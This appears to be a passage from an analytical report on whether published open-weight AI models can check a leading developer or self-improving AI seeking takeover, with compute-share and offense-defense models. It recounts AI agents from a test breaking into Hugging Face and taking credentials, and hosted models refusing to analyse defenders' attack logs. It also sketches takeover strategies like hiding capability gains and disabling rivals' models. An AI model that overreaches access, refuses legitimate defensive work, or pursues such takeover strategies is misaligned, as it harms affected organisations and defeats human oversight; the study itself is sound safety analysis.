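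Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models. Besides Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek, they include Alibaba, which makes the Qwen series, and the phone maker Xiaomi. In September 2026 Xiaomi said its MiMo-V2.6-Pro had scored higher than GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 on Artificial Analysis's main index, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*. Companies outside China that publish weights include Meta, Amazon and France's Mistral AI. Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B, released in April 2024, scored 121 on Epoch's index, while the original GPT-4, released thirteen months earlier, scored 126.

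Leading developers do publish model weights, but seldom those of their best models. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b on August 5, 2025, and began selling access to GPT-5 two days later. Epoch scores gpt-oss-120b at 141 and GPT-5 at 150. Google likewise releases the weights of its Gemma models but sells access to its separate Gemini models.

Meta released the weights of Muse Spark on October 15, according to its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies the version as 1.2, an update of the April model. Its weights consist of 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion at a time. Two high-end Apple desktop computers can run it, as CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* also reports.

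Meta's license for Muse Spark Open is more restrictive than DeepSeek's. According to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*, a business with more than $20 million in annual revenue needs a separate agreement with Meta before it can sell access to the model, while DeepSeek lets anyone host its models commercially. Meta's terms may reduce the number of companies already running the model when an emergency begins, though a group resisting a takeover would probably ignore them.

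The lag also depends on what companies choose to withhold. When Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model in April, Epoch scored it at 155.1, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6 from two months earlier. No open-weight model in Epoch's data had a comparable score, and even Kimi K2.6, which came out twelve days later, was 3.5 points lower. Meta could therefore have shortened the lag considerably by publishing at once. By October, when Meta did publish, it had launched a stronger model, Muse Wonder, which it intends to keep proprietary, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026).

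Alibaba similarly sells its larger Qwen 4 model only through an API. A company that is behind can win users by giving its model away, but it has less reason to do so as it approaches the lead. The hedge therefore depends on companies that stay close to the frontier and still find it worthwhile to publish their models.

### Why the followers stay close

A follower can reach a given level of capability with far less compute than the first developer needed. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, published in January 2026, with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. It estimates 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5 but labels that figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 and GPT-5 scored 150, so Moonshot came close within six months with roughly a tenth of the training compute.

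The followers' own research is part of the explanation. In August 2026 Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training" (quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3*, 2026). Post-training is the further training done after the first and usually most expensive stage. Relying on it let Z.ai release a successor in about two months. Followers also learn from each other, because anyone can examine a published model's design and many developers describe their training methods in papers. Meta even allows others to distill smaller models from Muse Spark Open.

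Tom's Hardware describes a widespread belief that Chinese developers made much of their recent progress by distilling closed American models, and adds that several leading Chinese laboratories deny it. Z.ai's statement about GLM-5.3 does not settle the dispute, since post-training is also the stage at which a developer would most naturally use another model's answers. The lower compute does not settle it either, because better methods and copied answers would both reduce the compute needed.

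The Decoder's headline on the Kimi K3 tests suggests that distillation may explain why the model is so weak on cyber exploits. That would make sense if closed models refuse most requests to attack real software, because a developer training on their answers would then have few good examples. But Moonshot may instead have put less work into cyber.

American developers are making distillation harder. Anthropic described new defenses in October 2026, and developers increasingly hide a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Without that text, a developer copying the model can imitate its answers but not the steps that led to them. Tom's Hardware, citing The Information, reports that DeepSeek is now struggling with these obstacles. If Chinese progress slows sharply in 2027, that would be some evidence that distillation had mattered, but it would not be conclusive,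 because the US government has also made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad. Z.ai has allegedly delayed releases for lack of chips.

### If the leader stops selling access

A company preparing to dominate others might stop selling its best model, or sell only a weaker version. Followers could then no longer distill the best model. They could still distill the models of other closed developers and of each other, but that alone would not take them past the best model they could access. They would have to make the rest of the progress themselves, without knowing what the leader's system could do.

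If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all withheld their new models, published models would catch up with the last ones on sale within months, and public estimates would show the lag shrinking to zero while the real gap grew. If only one of them withheld its models, followers could still copy its competitors' models and researchers could still use them as a benchmark, provided those competitors were close behind. The short lag of recent years therefore shows that followers can keep up with companies that sell what they build, but it is weak evidence that they could keep up with a company that had stopped selling its models.

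### Dependence on governments

Governments had not stopped developers from publishing model weights by December 2026, as Moonshot and Amazon had each released a leading open-weight model in the previous five weeks. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a voluntary White House framework for reviewing the cyber risks of advanced models reportedly applies to certain closed models but so far not to open ones. The chip restrictions don't make publication illegal, but they may leave Chinese developers with less to publish.

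The leading open-weight models also come mainly from China. By Raschka's measure, the best Chinese open-weight model on December 3 was about three months behind the closed frontier, and the best American one was about six months behind. If China's government had forbidden its companies to publish weights that autumn, the lag would have roughly doubled.

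## Can a published model check a system that improves itself?

A published model that is four months behind the leading system may be nearly as good or much weaker, depending on how much AI improves in that time. Four months bring a modest gain while people do most of the research, but could bring a much larger one if the leading system begins to do the research itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, warn that even small differences in skill between developers could then become large differences in power.

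### How a lag in months becomes a gap in power

A simple model shows the effect. Suppose that the work an AI developer can get from one chip doubles every D months, because its models become better or cheaper to run, and that the best published model is m months old. The leader has had time for m/D doublings since then, so it gets a = 2^(m/D) times as much work from each chip as people who run the published model. If the leader has a share f of the world's compute, and everyone else runs the published model on the rest, the leader's share of the total effective capacity is

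f × a / (f × a + 1 − f)

The table uses a lag of four months (the average that Bogaart and colleagues give for the first part of 2026) and a leader with 10 percent of the world's compute.

| Time for work per chip to double | Growth if this lasted a year | Leader's advantage per chip | Leader's share of effective capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 times | 2 times | 18% |
| 1 month | about 4,100 times | 16 times | 64% |
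| Half a month | about 17 million times | 256 times | 97% |

These figures are illustrative, not a forecast. The leader would have to sustain the absurd-looking yearly rates in the lower rows for only four months.

The top row is closest to the present. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of how fast the compute needed to train a model to a given level is falling. Apart from a lower figure for small models, these range from 2.5-fold to tenfold a year, so efficiency doubles about every 9 months at the slow end and every 3.6 months at the fast end. These estimates measure training efficiency, not the work a finished model does per chip. If the two improve at similar rates, a leader four months ahead gets 1.4 to 2.2 times as much work from each chip. At the slow end, a leader with 10 percent of the chips would have 13 percent of the capacity, and a published model would be a real counterweight.

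This calculation leaves out other closed developers, which may matter more than the published model does. Suppose that work per chip doubles every month and that rival laboratories with a quarter of the world's compute are one month behind the leader. The leader's share of capacity falls from 64 to 38 percent, because the rivals now have 47 percent. People who run the published model have 65 percent of the chips but only 15 percent of the capacity, so most of the protection comes from the closed rivals.

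The model also assumes that everyone else's chips are used against the leader. Most of them would already be in use for other work, such as recommending videos or answering customers' questions, and their owners would need time to agree that there was an emergency. If only a tenth of the remaining compute were used against the leader, a leader with 10 percent of the world's chips would have 69 percent of the capacity in the contest, even at the slowest speed in the table.

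More copies also cannot always replace a better model. If a model cannot recognize a certain kind of software flaw, a thousand copies of it may all miss what one copy of a better model would find. The formula understates the leader's advantage on tasks like this, but overstates it on others. For example, a power station that has disconnected its controls from the internet is harder to attack whichever model the attacker uses.

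The most doubtful assumption is that the lag would stay at four months once the leader sped up, because followers would not have the system that was doing the leader's research. Suppose the leader's doubling time falls from four months to one while the followers still need four. The leader's advantage is 16-fold after four months, as in the table, but 128-fold after eight. The followers might do better if they could learn from the leader's products or if their own models also accelerated research, but they would do worse if the leader stopped selling its best model.

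### Zuckerberg's dilemma

Zuckerberg raises this problem in his essay for Meta. He writes that once AI systems can improve themselves, any laboratory that does not let its system direct a lot of compute toward self-improvement will fall behind. But a system that worked on its own efficiency might get 100 or more times as much intelligence from each gigawatt. It could then outweigh everyone else's systems combined while running on a fraction of the world's compute, about 1 percent by the formula above.

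To become 100 times as efficient as a model four months old, a system would have to double its efficiency roughly every 18 days. If efficiency triples each year, the same gain takes more than four years. Zuckerberg's scenario is therefore a problem for published models if self-improvement is extremely fast, or if the leader can hide its gains for years.

He considers whether several laboratories might reach self-improvement at about the same time, so that their systems check each other. He doubts that this is enough, because people would be relying on the benevolence of systems they do not direct. His main remedy is to keep most of the world's machine intelligence working on goals that people set. Meta, other laboratories and cloud companies would build enough compute to stay competitive in self-improvement while committing "the significant majority" to people's own goals.

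A majority of the chips would not be enough on Zuckerberg's own numbers. If the companies gave 80 percent of their compute to people's goals and 20 percent to self-improving systems that were 100 times as efficient, the self-improving systems would have 96 percent of the effective capacity. The remedy works only if people's agents receive each efficiency gain almost as soon as the self-improving systems find it.

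How well this check works therefore depends on how companies divide their chips and how quickly they pass on improvements. They could do both through their own services without publishing any weights. Publishing weights promptly would help spread the gains to people who own chips elsewhere, but it would not give anyone more chips. Zuckerberg leaves the division of compute to the companies. He wants laboratories to watch self-improving systems closely and to coordinate if one behaves harmfully, but he proposes no way for one company to verify how another is using its data centers. If he is right that a laboratory falls behind when it devotes too little compute to self-improvement, each company has a reason to devote more than it promised.

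### Running a trillion-parameter model

The hedge also works only if people who hold published models have enough compute to act as a check. Many organizations can run a single copy. The main obstacle is memory, because the machines must hold all of the model's parameters while it runs. A trillion parameters at one byte each take up about 1,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, a common data-center chip, holds 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone need 13 chips, and in practice the owner would use two servers of eight chips each. Storing each parameter in half a byte loses some accuracy but lets the weights fit on one such server.

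Many large models use only a small part of their parameters for each word, which reduces the arithmetic required but not the memory. This is why two Apple desktops can run Muse Spark Open, though far more slowly than a data center could. A hospital, a university or a small country's government could therefore run a model of this size, and no company could switch it off remotely.

OpenAI could run far more copies of a model than a university could. If each copy needs 16 H100s, a university with 160 chips could run ten. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), enough to run more than 100,000 copies. OpenAI could not have used all its chips to run copies, because it also needs them for research, but the university has other work for its chips too.

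Keeping up with a system that improves itself would take still more. As Alexander observed, people who download a model can use it but cannot build its successor. A large part of the reason is the compute needed for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI spent about 10 percent of its research compute on final training runs and the rest on experiments. Someone who received the leader's weights for free would avoid paying for the final run but would still have to pay for the experiments that lead to the next model.

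### Who has the world's compute

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. It converts different chips to H100-equivalents by comparing their peak speed in a common type of calculation, so the figures are only a rough guide to real performance. The data also omit some owners.

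Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone has about a quarter of total AI computing capacity (around 5 million H100-equivalents). All Chinese companies together have just over 5 percent, and their share has been falling. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and computers rented abroad, but Epoch doubts that smuggling comes close to making up the difference. Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models but own few of the chips that could run many copies of them.

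Owners and users are often different companies. OpenAI rents nearly all its compute, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents from Google and Amazon. Epoch's median estimates of what the leading laboratories were using in December 2025 are:

| Laboratory | H100-equivalents in use | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
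| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI has 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute, so the 10 percent in the illustration is realistic for a single laboratory. Even SpaceXAI, the smallest user in the table, had about three times as much compute as Zuckerberg's self-improving system would need. All five users together probably used less than half of the total.

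This leaves a lot of compute outside the leading laboratories, which is the best evidence for the second premise. But much of it belongs to those laboratories' parent companies. Google told investors that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, whose customers include Anthropic. If Google were the company seeking dominance, it could try to take those chips back, and it would gain the compute its opponents lost. With a quarter of the world's chips, Google would have 40 percent of the effective capacity if it got twice as much from each chip as everyone else did, and 84 percent if it got 16 times as much.

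Companies that rent data centers to a leading laboratory can also restrain it, with or without a published model. If OpenAI or Anthropic tried to seize power, the owners of its data centers could cut off the electricity, provided they noticed in time and the laboratory's system had not already spread to other machines.

An American government that took control of the five companies would have about 71 percent of the world's compute, minus any data centers abroad that it could not reach. If every country used the same model, it would also have 71 percent of effective capacity, and if its model were twice as efficient as the others, it would have 83 percent. Other countries might still deter it with nuclear weapons or other means, but they could not match its AI capacity by downloading weights.

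The leading laboratories' share is also likely to grow. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled. If those rates continued, two companies with a combined 20 percent of the world's compute would have about 80 percent within five years, according to an illustration by Epoch. Epoch does not expect the trend to continue unchanged, since it would require enormous investment. But better models bring in revenue, which pays for more chips. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The company then agreed to pay its competitor xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent all of the Colossus 1 data center, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of its successor.

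### Clouds, chips and a hosting site

Users of open-weight models who lack suitable machines rent them, often from large cloud companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that the biggest clouds sell access to open-weight models alongside those of OpenAI and Anthropic. A business that uses a Chinese open-weight model on Amazon's servers can move to another cloud more easily than one that depends on a closed model. But Amazon can still close the business's account, and if the large clouds acted together or under government orders, many users would have nowhere to run the model.

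Most of those clouds depend on one chip maker, Nvidia. About three quarters of Google's compute comes from chips it designed itself, but the other four large American owners rely mainly on Nvidia's, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. In China, after American export rules tightened, Huawei overtook Nvidia during 2025 as the main source of AI computing power, at least by the chips' rated speed. Existing chips would keep working if Nvidia stopped supplying new ones, so this dependence would matter more in a contest lasting years than in one lasting weeks.

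Nvidia is also buying the main website for sharing open-weight models. In September 2026 it announced that it had agreed to pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, which has more than 18 million users and hosts over 3 million models. Nvidia promised that the site would remain open to every model builder and that users would not need Nvidia's chips. A year earlier Hugging Face had turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia, reportedly because it did not want one dominant investor (Fortune, 2026). HotHardware's *It's Official* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, as calling concentration of power "the biggest risk in AI".

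Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face was not yet final in the autumn, and Nvidia expects to complete it in the first half of 2027. According to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, Justice Department officials have asked whether the deal would let Nvidia take control of a fundamental distribution point for AI.

Nvidia has good reason to keep its promise, because more people using open-weight models means more demand for chips. Controlling Hugging Face also gives less power than controlling chips, because anyone who has downloaded a model can pass it on by other means, and the site's owner cannot delete those copies. The site matters most in a new model's first days, when few people have it. If published models have to be only weeks old to be useful against a quickly improving system, a short interruption to the site could weaken the hedge.

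### Is fast self-improvement near?

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep speeding up without additional researchers or chips, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. Improvements tend to become harder to find as the easy ones run out, so the AI's usefulness has to grow faster than the difficulty of the problems. Automating all AI research would not be enough by itself.

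By one rough calculation, AI progress can sustain itself if each point a model gains on Epoch's Capabilities Index makes research about 15 percent more productive. Research effort and training efficiency have both been tripling each year, which suggests that after each doubling of efficiency, researchers need about twice the effort to achieve the next doubling equally fast. Each doubling also adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the index. If those points make research about twice as productive, the better model supplies the extra effort.

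Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure by comparing two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI clearly helped programmers. In a survey for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff said AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. This is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very probably overestimated the gain.

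The result depends heavily on uncertain inputs. One estimate has efficiency improving tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, which Anthropic's figure of 9 percent would exceed. But technical workers surveyed by METR, which measures what AI systems can do, reported productivity gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Even a doubling over 16 points is about 4 percent per point, still below the lower threshold. Anthropic's figure is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think each point now raises productivity more than it used to.

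Self-improvement could widen a lead even if it never became self-sustaining. Epoch found an average gap of eight points on the index in early 2026. If each point makes research 9 percent more productive, with gains compounding, that gap would make the leader's research about twice as productive as that of a follower who had only the best published model. This extrapolates from a rough estimate, but it is one reason to doubt that the lag would stay fixed.

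The laboratories' own measurements show rapid change. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also reports that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions than human researchers about what to do next in AI research 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for models from 2025. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

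Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of these agents, valued at the prices the company charges customers, has recently been doubling about every month. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's use rises from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 a day in late August. Willison guesses that the sharp rise in late July began when employees gained access to the model that OpenAI released in September as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, OpenAI's researchers had been working with the model for over a month before anyone outside the company could test it.

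None of these figures measures how much faster AI is improving. Engineers can merge eight times as much code without making eight times as many discoveries, and researchers may spend more on agents because each one does more work of modest value. The companies also chose which figures to publish. But OpenAI probably wouldn't devote so much scarce compute to coding agents if its researchers found them useless.

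METR has tested agents more directly on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that contestants had made training 33 times as fast through 82 improvements. METR gave six AI models a highly optimized version and up to $10,000 each, and they made it only slightly faster. METR estimates, with great uncertainty, that human contestants needed about 16 hours of work for each further 1% improvement, so the remaining gains were hard for people too. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to a robot that picks the low apples and leaves the rest to people.

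An acceleration may be short if agents exhaust the easy improvements. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts" in which AI quickly improves one part of the training process until another part becomes the bottleneck. A program that already uses its chips at 50 percent of their maximum speed can become at most twice as fast. Followers could catch up once the leader had used up such gains, so a published model might only have to help its holders survive the months until then. Their survival would depend on how quickly the leader could turn a temporary advantage into lasting control.

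A shortage of chips could also stop an acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues cite research finding that better algorithms improved efficiency by about 2.5 times a year for frontier models but only 1.5 times for small ones. If many improvements work only at large scale, a leader with a fixed number of chips will eventually run out of gains. Holders of published models who have little compute would also benefit less from the leader's newest methods, even if the leader gave them away.

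AI may also become much better at a few things first. The paper predicts early acceleration in tasks where a computer can easily check the answer, such as programming and mathematics, and slower progress in messier fields. A leader could then have a very large advantage in software while remaining ordinary at building factories or commanding an army. That would make world domination harder, but breaking into computers is largely a software task, and the leader could do it to disable other people's copies of a published model.

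In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Parker Whitfill write that none of the evidence for bottlenecks is overwhelming and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Forecasters surveyed in 2025 were more sceptical. The median expert gave a 20 percent chance that effective compute (the amount of training compute combined with the efficiency of the methods) would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8 percent. If work per chip went from doubling every four months to doubling three times as fast, a leader four months ahead would get eight times as much work from each chip as everyone else. With 10 percent of the world's compute, it would have 47 percent of the effective capacity.

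Cunningham and colleagues ask the laboratories to publish how fast their training methods are becoming more efficient, how they divide research spending between people and different uses of compute, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Without these numbers, people relying on a published model might not learn until the leading laboratory released a much stronger model that its doubling time had fallen from four months to one, and a company planning a takeover would not need to release such a model.

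## Does defense keep pace when both sides hold the same model?

Even if a published model is as good as the leader's and the people who hold it have plenty of compute, they still have to stop an attack before it succeeds. Whether they can depends on the offense-defense balance, which is how much time or resources defenders need to stop an attack, relative to what the attacker needs to carry it out. For software, the balance may come to favor defenders, because they can find and repair flaws before anyone exploits them. For pandemics, it looks much worse for defenders, because even if they understand a virus, people remain unprotected until a vaccine or treatment reaches them.

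### Attack time, defense time and lag

In a draft paper called *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether one AI system will come to dominate the future or several will share it. Their simplest model has two power-seeking systems. The first attacks the second as soon as it can, and the second prepares a defense as soon as it can. The outcome depends on three lengths of time:

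- a, the time the first system needs to plan and carry out an attack
- d, the time the second system needs to prepare a defense
- l, the lag between the first system and the second

The first system wins if a < l + d, so the defense holds if

l + d < a

The time each system takes to become capable of fighting is assumed to be the same for both, so it cancels out of the inequality. A defender that works exactly as fast as the attacker still loses, because it starts later.

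In a hypothetical example, an attack takes 30 days, and defenders with an equally good model can repair the weakness in 10 days. If they get the model 15 days after the attacker, they finish on day 25 and the defense holds. If they get it 120 days after, they finish on day 130, which is 100 days too late. Now suppose the attacker is making a virus and the defense is a vaccine that takes 300 days to develop and deliver. That defense fails even if both sides get the model on the same day.

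Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give two numerical illustrations. When the lag is months long and both attack and defense take days, the first system has at least a 92 percent chance of winning. When the lag averages 15 days, attacks average 30 days and defenses average 3 days, its chance is about 0.3 percent. Neither illustration is a forecast, but the first is closer to the recent position of open-weight models. If repairs take 10 days, a published model four months behind the leader would help in time only against attacks that take more than about 130 days.

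In this model, publishing weights helps defenders only by shortening l. But it also gives the AI model to people who could not have attacked with it before. These new attackers can download it on the same day as the defenders, so there is no lag between them, and the defense holds only if d is less than a. In the example, the software repair meets this condition with 20 days to spare, and the vaccine misses it by 270 days.

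Defenders could make up the difference with a head start. If a developer gave them the model h days before publishing it, they would need d to be less than a + h. But even a 270-day head start would help vaccine developers little unless they could guess which virus an attacker would choose.

An attacker that could win may still decide not to try. In a later version of the model, the first system weighs its chance of victory against the consequences of failure. If victory is worth 100 to it, leaving its rival alone is worth 50, and a failed attack is worth 0 because the rival would retaliate, it needs a better than 50 percent chance of winning to justify an attack. If a failed attack is worth 40, a 17 percent chance is enough. Published weights could deter a company or government by leaving more of its victims able to strike back, but they would not deter a terrorist who expects to die anyway.

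The inequality can mislead in both directions. Defenders can make backups before they have an equally good AI model, so a long lag may matter less than the inequality suggests. But the mathematical model behind it treats a completed defense as permanent, while programmers keep adding new flaws to real software. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also think their model fits a conflict between AI systems better than one between AI and humanity. Humans have no lag in the relevant sense, and disempowering them would probably look more like a conventional war than a computer intrusion.

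### When both sides get better at finding flaws

Many serious cyberattacks rely on a zero-day, a software flaw known to the attacker but not to the software's developers or users. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) ask who benefits when attackers and defenders both put more effort into finding such flaws. Giving both sides a better AI model has much the same effect as each side hiring more people to look.

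In their simple model, a system contains N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defenders find D. Each side finds flaws at random and independently of the other. The chance that the defenders have missed any particular flaw is therefore 1 − D/N, and the attacker can expect to have

A × (1 − D/N)

zero-days. Suppose there are 100 flaws. If each side finds 10, the attacker can expect 9 that the defenders have missed. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. If each finds 90, the number is back to 9, and if each finds all 100, the attacker has none.

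Equal improvements on both sides help the attacker at first and the defenders later. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions and compare it to building a wall along a border. A wall along half the border does little good because the attacker can go around it, so a complete wall is worth much more than twice as much as half of one.

The formula gives an awkward result for open weights. Suppose the leader's model can find 80 of the 100 flaws, while everyone else's older models can find 20. Suppose also that criminals and defenders both use the best model they can get and search equally hard.

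| Best model available to outsiders | Zero-days the leader has | Zero-days criminals have |
|---|---|---|
| An old model that finds 20 flaws | 64 | 16 |
| A published model that finds 50 | 40 | 25 |
| The leader's own model, which finds 80 | 16 | 16 |

Publication weakens the leader in both cases. But publishing a model well behind the leader's also helps criminals, while publishing the leader's own model neither helps nor hurts them. Most published models are behind the leader's, so publishing them may increase ordinary crime even as it reduces the leader's advantage. Defenders can change this by searching harder. If they found 75 flaws with the published model while criminals still found 50, the criminals would have about 12 zero-days, fewer than before publication.

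The figures probably understate the value of publication in one respect. Two people running the same model are likely to find many of the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this overlap helps defenders. In the extreme case, defenders with a published model would find every flaw that criminals could find with it. They would still miss flaws that only a better, unpublished model could find, so the overlap protects them more from other downloaders than from the leader.

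Counting zero-days may also overstate how useful publication would be against a takeover. A leader with 16 zero-days instead of 64 may still have the one it needs to disable a rival's data center, and a repair protects only the machines whose owners install it. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that better automated tools for finding flaws could help either side in the short run, but would clearly favor defense in the long run if defenders could find most of the flaws in their systems faster than programmers introduced new ones.

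Technology may not reach that point by itself. The essay *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* criticizes what it calls "naive defensive acceleration", the belief that inventing better defenses is enough to make defense win. It says cheaper and better defenses do some good, but expresses doubt that many of the technologies people call defensive will make catastrophes less frequent.

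### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The best-known case of a company using an open-weight model in its own defense is from July 2026, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face and reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The agents came from an OpenAI test, although Hugging Face did not know this when it published its account on July 16.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company's security staff investigated what the agents had done. Using a log of more than 17,000 events, they needed to establish the order of the attack, list the credentials involved, and separate real damage from decoys. They first gave the log to leading closed models through commercial services, but the providers' safety systems blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the systems could not distinguish investigators from attackers.

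The staff then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines. Their analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Because the model ran locally, the attackers' data and the credentials in it stayed inside the company.

Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that defenders cannot have their tools flag their account or refuse to examine malicious code during an incident. With an open model, he said, they could work "without asking anyone's permission". His business depends on open models, but the refusals he complained about did happen. Sherman (2026) points out in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that if the United States had banned Chinese open models, Hugging Face would have had only the models that refused. But it might still have used an American open-weight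 model, though probably a weaker one.

The case is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model that no provider can stop them from using, and it shows that such a model can be useful without being the best. According to AISI, GLM-5.2 was several months behind the leading closed models in cyber skills, and at least one attacking agent ran on a model more capable than anything OpenAI had released. But a defender may only need a model that can read logs, which is easier than planning an intrusion.

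But GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face's staff understand what the agents had already done after the attack was detected, and did not itself defeat a stronger system. Some reporters credited it with detecting the attack, but Hugging Face credits a monitoring system that uses language models to sort security alerts, and its account does not name the models. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. Delangue thought his staff had caught the attack before the people behind it became involved, but since the agents came from a test, there may have been nobody waiting to continue it. An attacker seeking takeover might have used the same days to destroy the logs or disable the machines that ran GLM-5.2.

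Local analysis shortened d in the earlier inequality from days to hours for one part of the defense, but it could not undo the access the agents had gained before anyone noticed them. Hugging Face advises other companies to prepare for an incident by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves. A company that starts looking for suitable hardware during an attack may lose the time the model would save.

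David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, concluded that American companies had no reason to restrict their models on tasks that Chinese models would do. Hugging Face drew a narrower conclusion. It reported the problem to the providers but wrote that the case was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". A provider could also let verified security staff submit attack logs while keeping its restrictions for everyone else.

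In August 2026, Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* reported that OpenAI was releasing GPT-5.6 Sol to selected cyber defenders and that Anthropic had run a similar program with its Mythos model. Such programs give defenders stronger models than any they can download. But they help only the people the provider selects, and they would be of little use to anyone defending against the provider itself. An open-weight model is a useful backup for anyone who is not selected or who is defending against the provider, even if they usually prefer a closed model.

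### Defenders who obey the law

Attackers and defenders with the same model may still get unequal results because attackers can do things that defenders cannot. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* considers defensive AI systems that do what their owners intend, and whose owners are answerable to the law. An attacking system could copy itself onto hacked servers and hire people with stolen money. A defending system that pursued it onto other people's servers might be committing a crime.

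The restrictions on a defense depend on who runs it. A security company can protect its customers' machines but has few legal powers beyond them. The police can do more, but only after someone has broken a law and only within their own territory. An army can act abroad, but it risks starting a war. If an AI gained control through lawful persuasion and purchases, the police might have no grounds to intervene until it was too late.

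Lawful defenders also have advantages. They can ask courts and governments for help, use money and staff openly, and tell the public what is happening. A data-center owner may switch off a hostile program if the police ask, which the program's victims could not do by hacking. But these advantages take time to work, so they help more against a slow accumulation of power than against a sudden attack.

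Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, was also doubtful in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022). He argued that well-behaved AIs may not protect the world from an uncontrolled one, because destruction is often easier than protection and because responsible people will hesitate to let their AI take drastic or illegal measures. Publishing weights does not reduce this hesitation and may add to the defenders' disadvantage, since careless owners can remove restrictions that careful owners will keep.

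Defenders usually rely on several layers of protection and hope that one will stop what another misses. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that this fails if an attacker can win outright in a single domain. A country could have excellent cyber defenses and still fall to someone who released, or credibly threatened to release, a sufficiently deadly virus. The third premise therefore holds against a takeover only if defense keeps pace in every domain where defeat would be decisive.

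### Amodei and Zuckerberg on biology

Defense looks least likely to keep pace in biology. Amodei explained his doubts about open weights in a statement that Anthropic published in late July 2026. He thought broad access was at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders.

His example was a model that could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. He wrote that defending against such a virus would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American program to develop and distribute Covid-19 vaccines. Time had quoted a similar objection to an earlier letter by Zuckerberg from Andrea Miotti of the campaign group Control AI. Miotti said that a virus can kill within days, while deploying a treatment can take years.

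Biology also lacks the feature that eventually helps defenders in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software, where defenders who find the same flaw as an attacker can repair it and make the attacker's discovery useless. Identifying an attacker's virus doesn't make it any less dangerous. Defenders still have to design a vaccine, test it, make billions of doses and persuade people to take them. AI might shorten the design stage from months to days but leave most of the other work to do.

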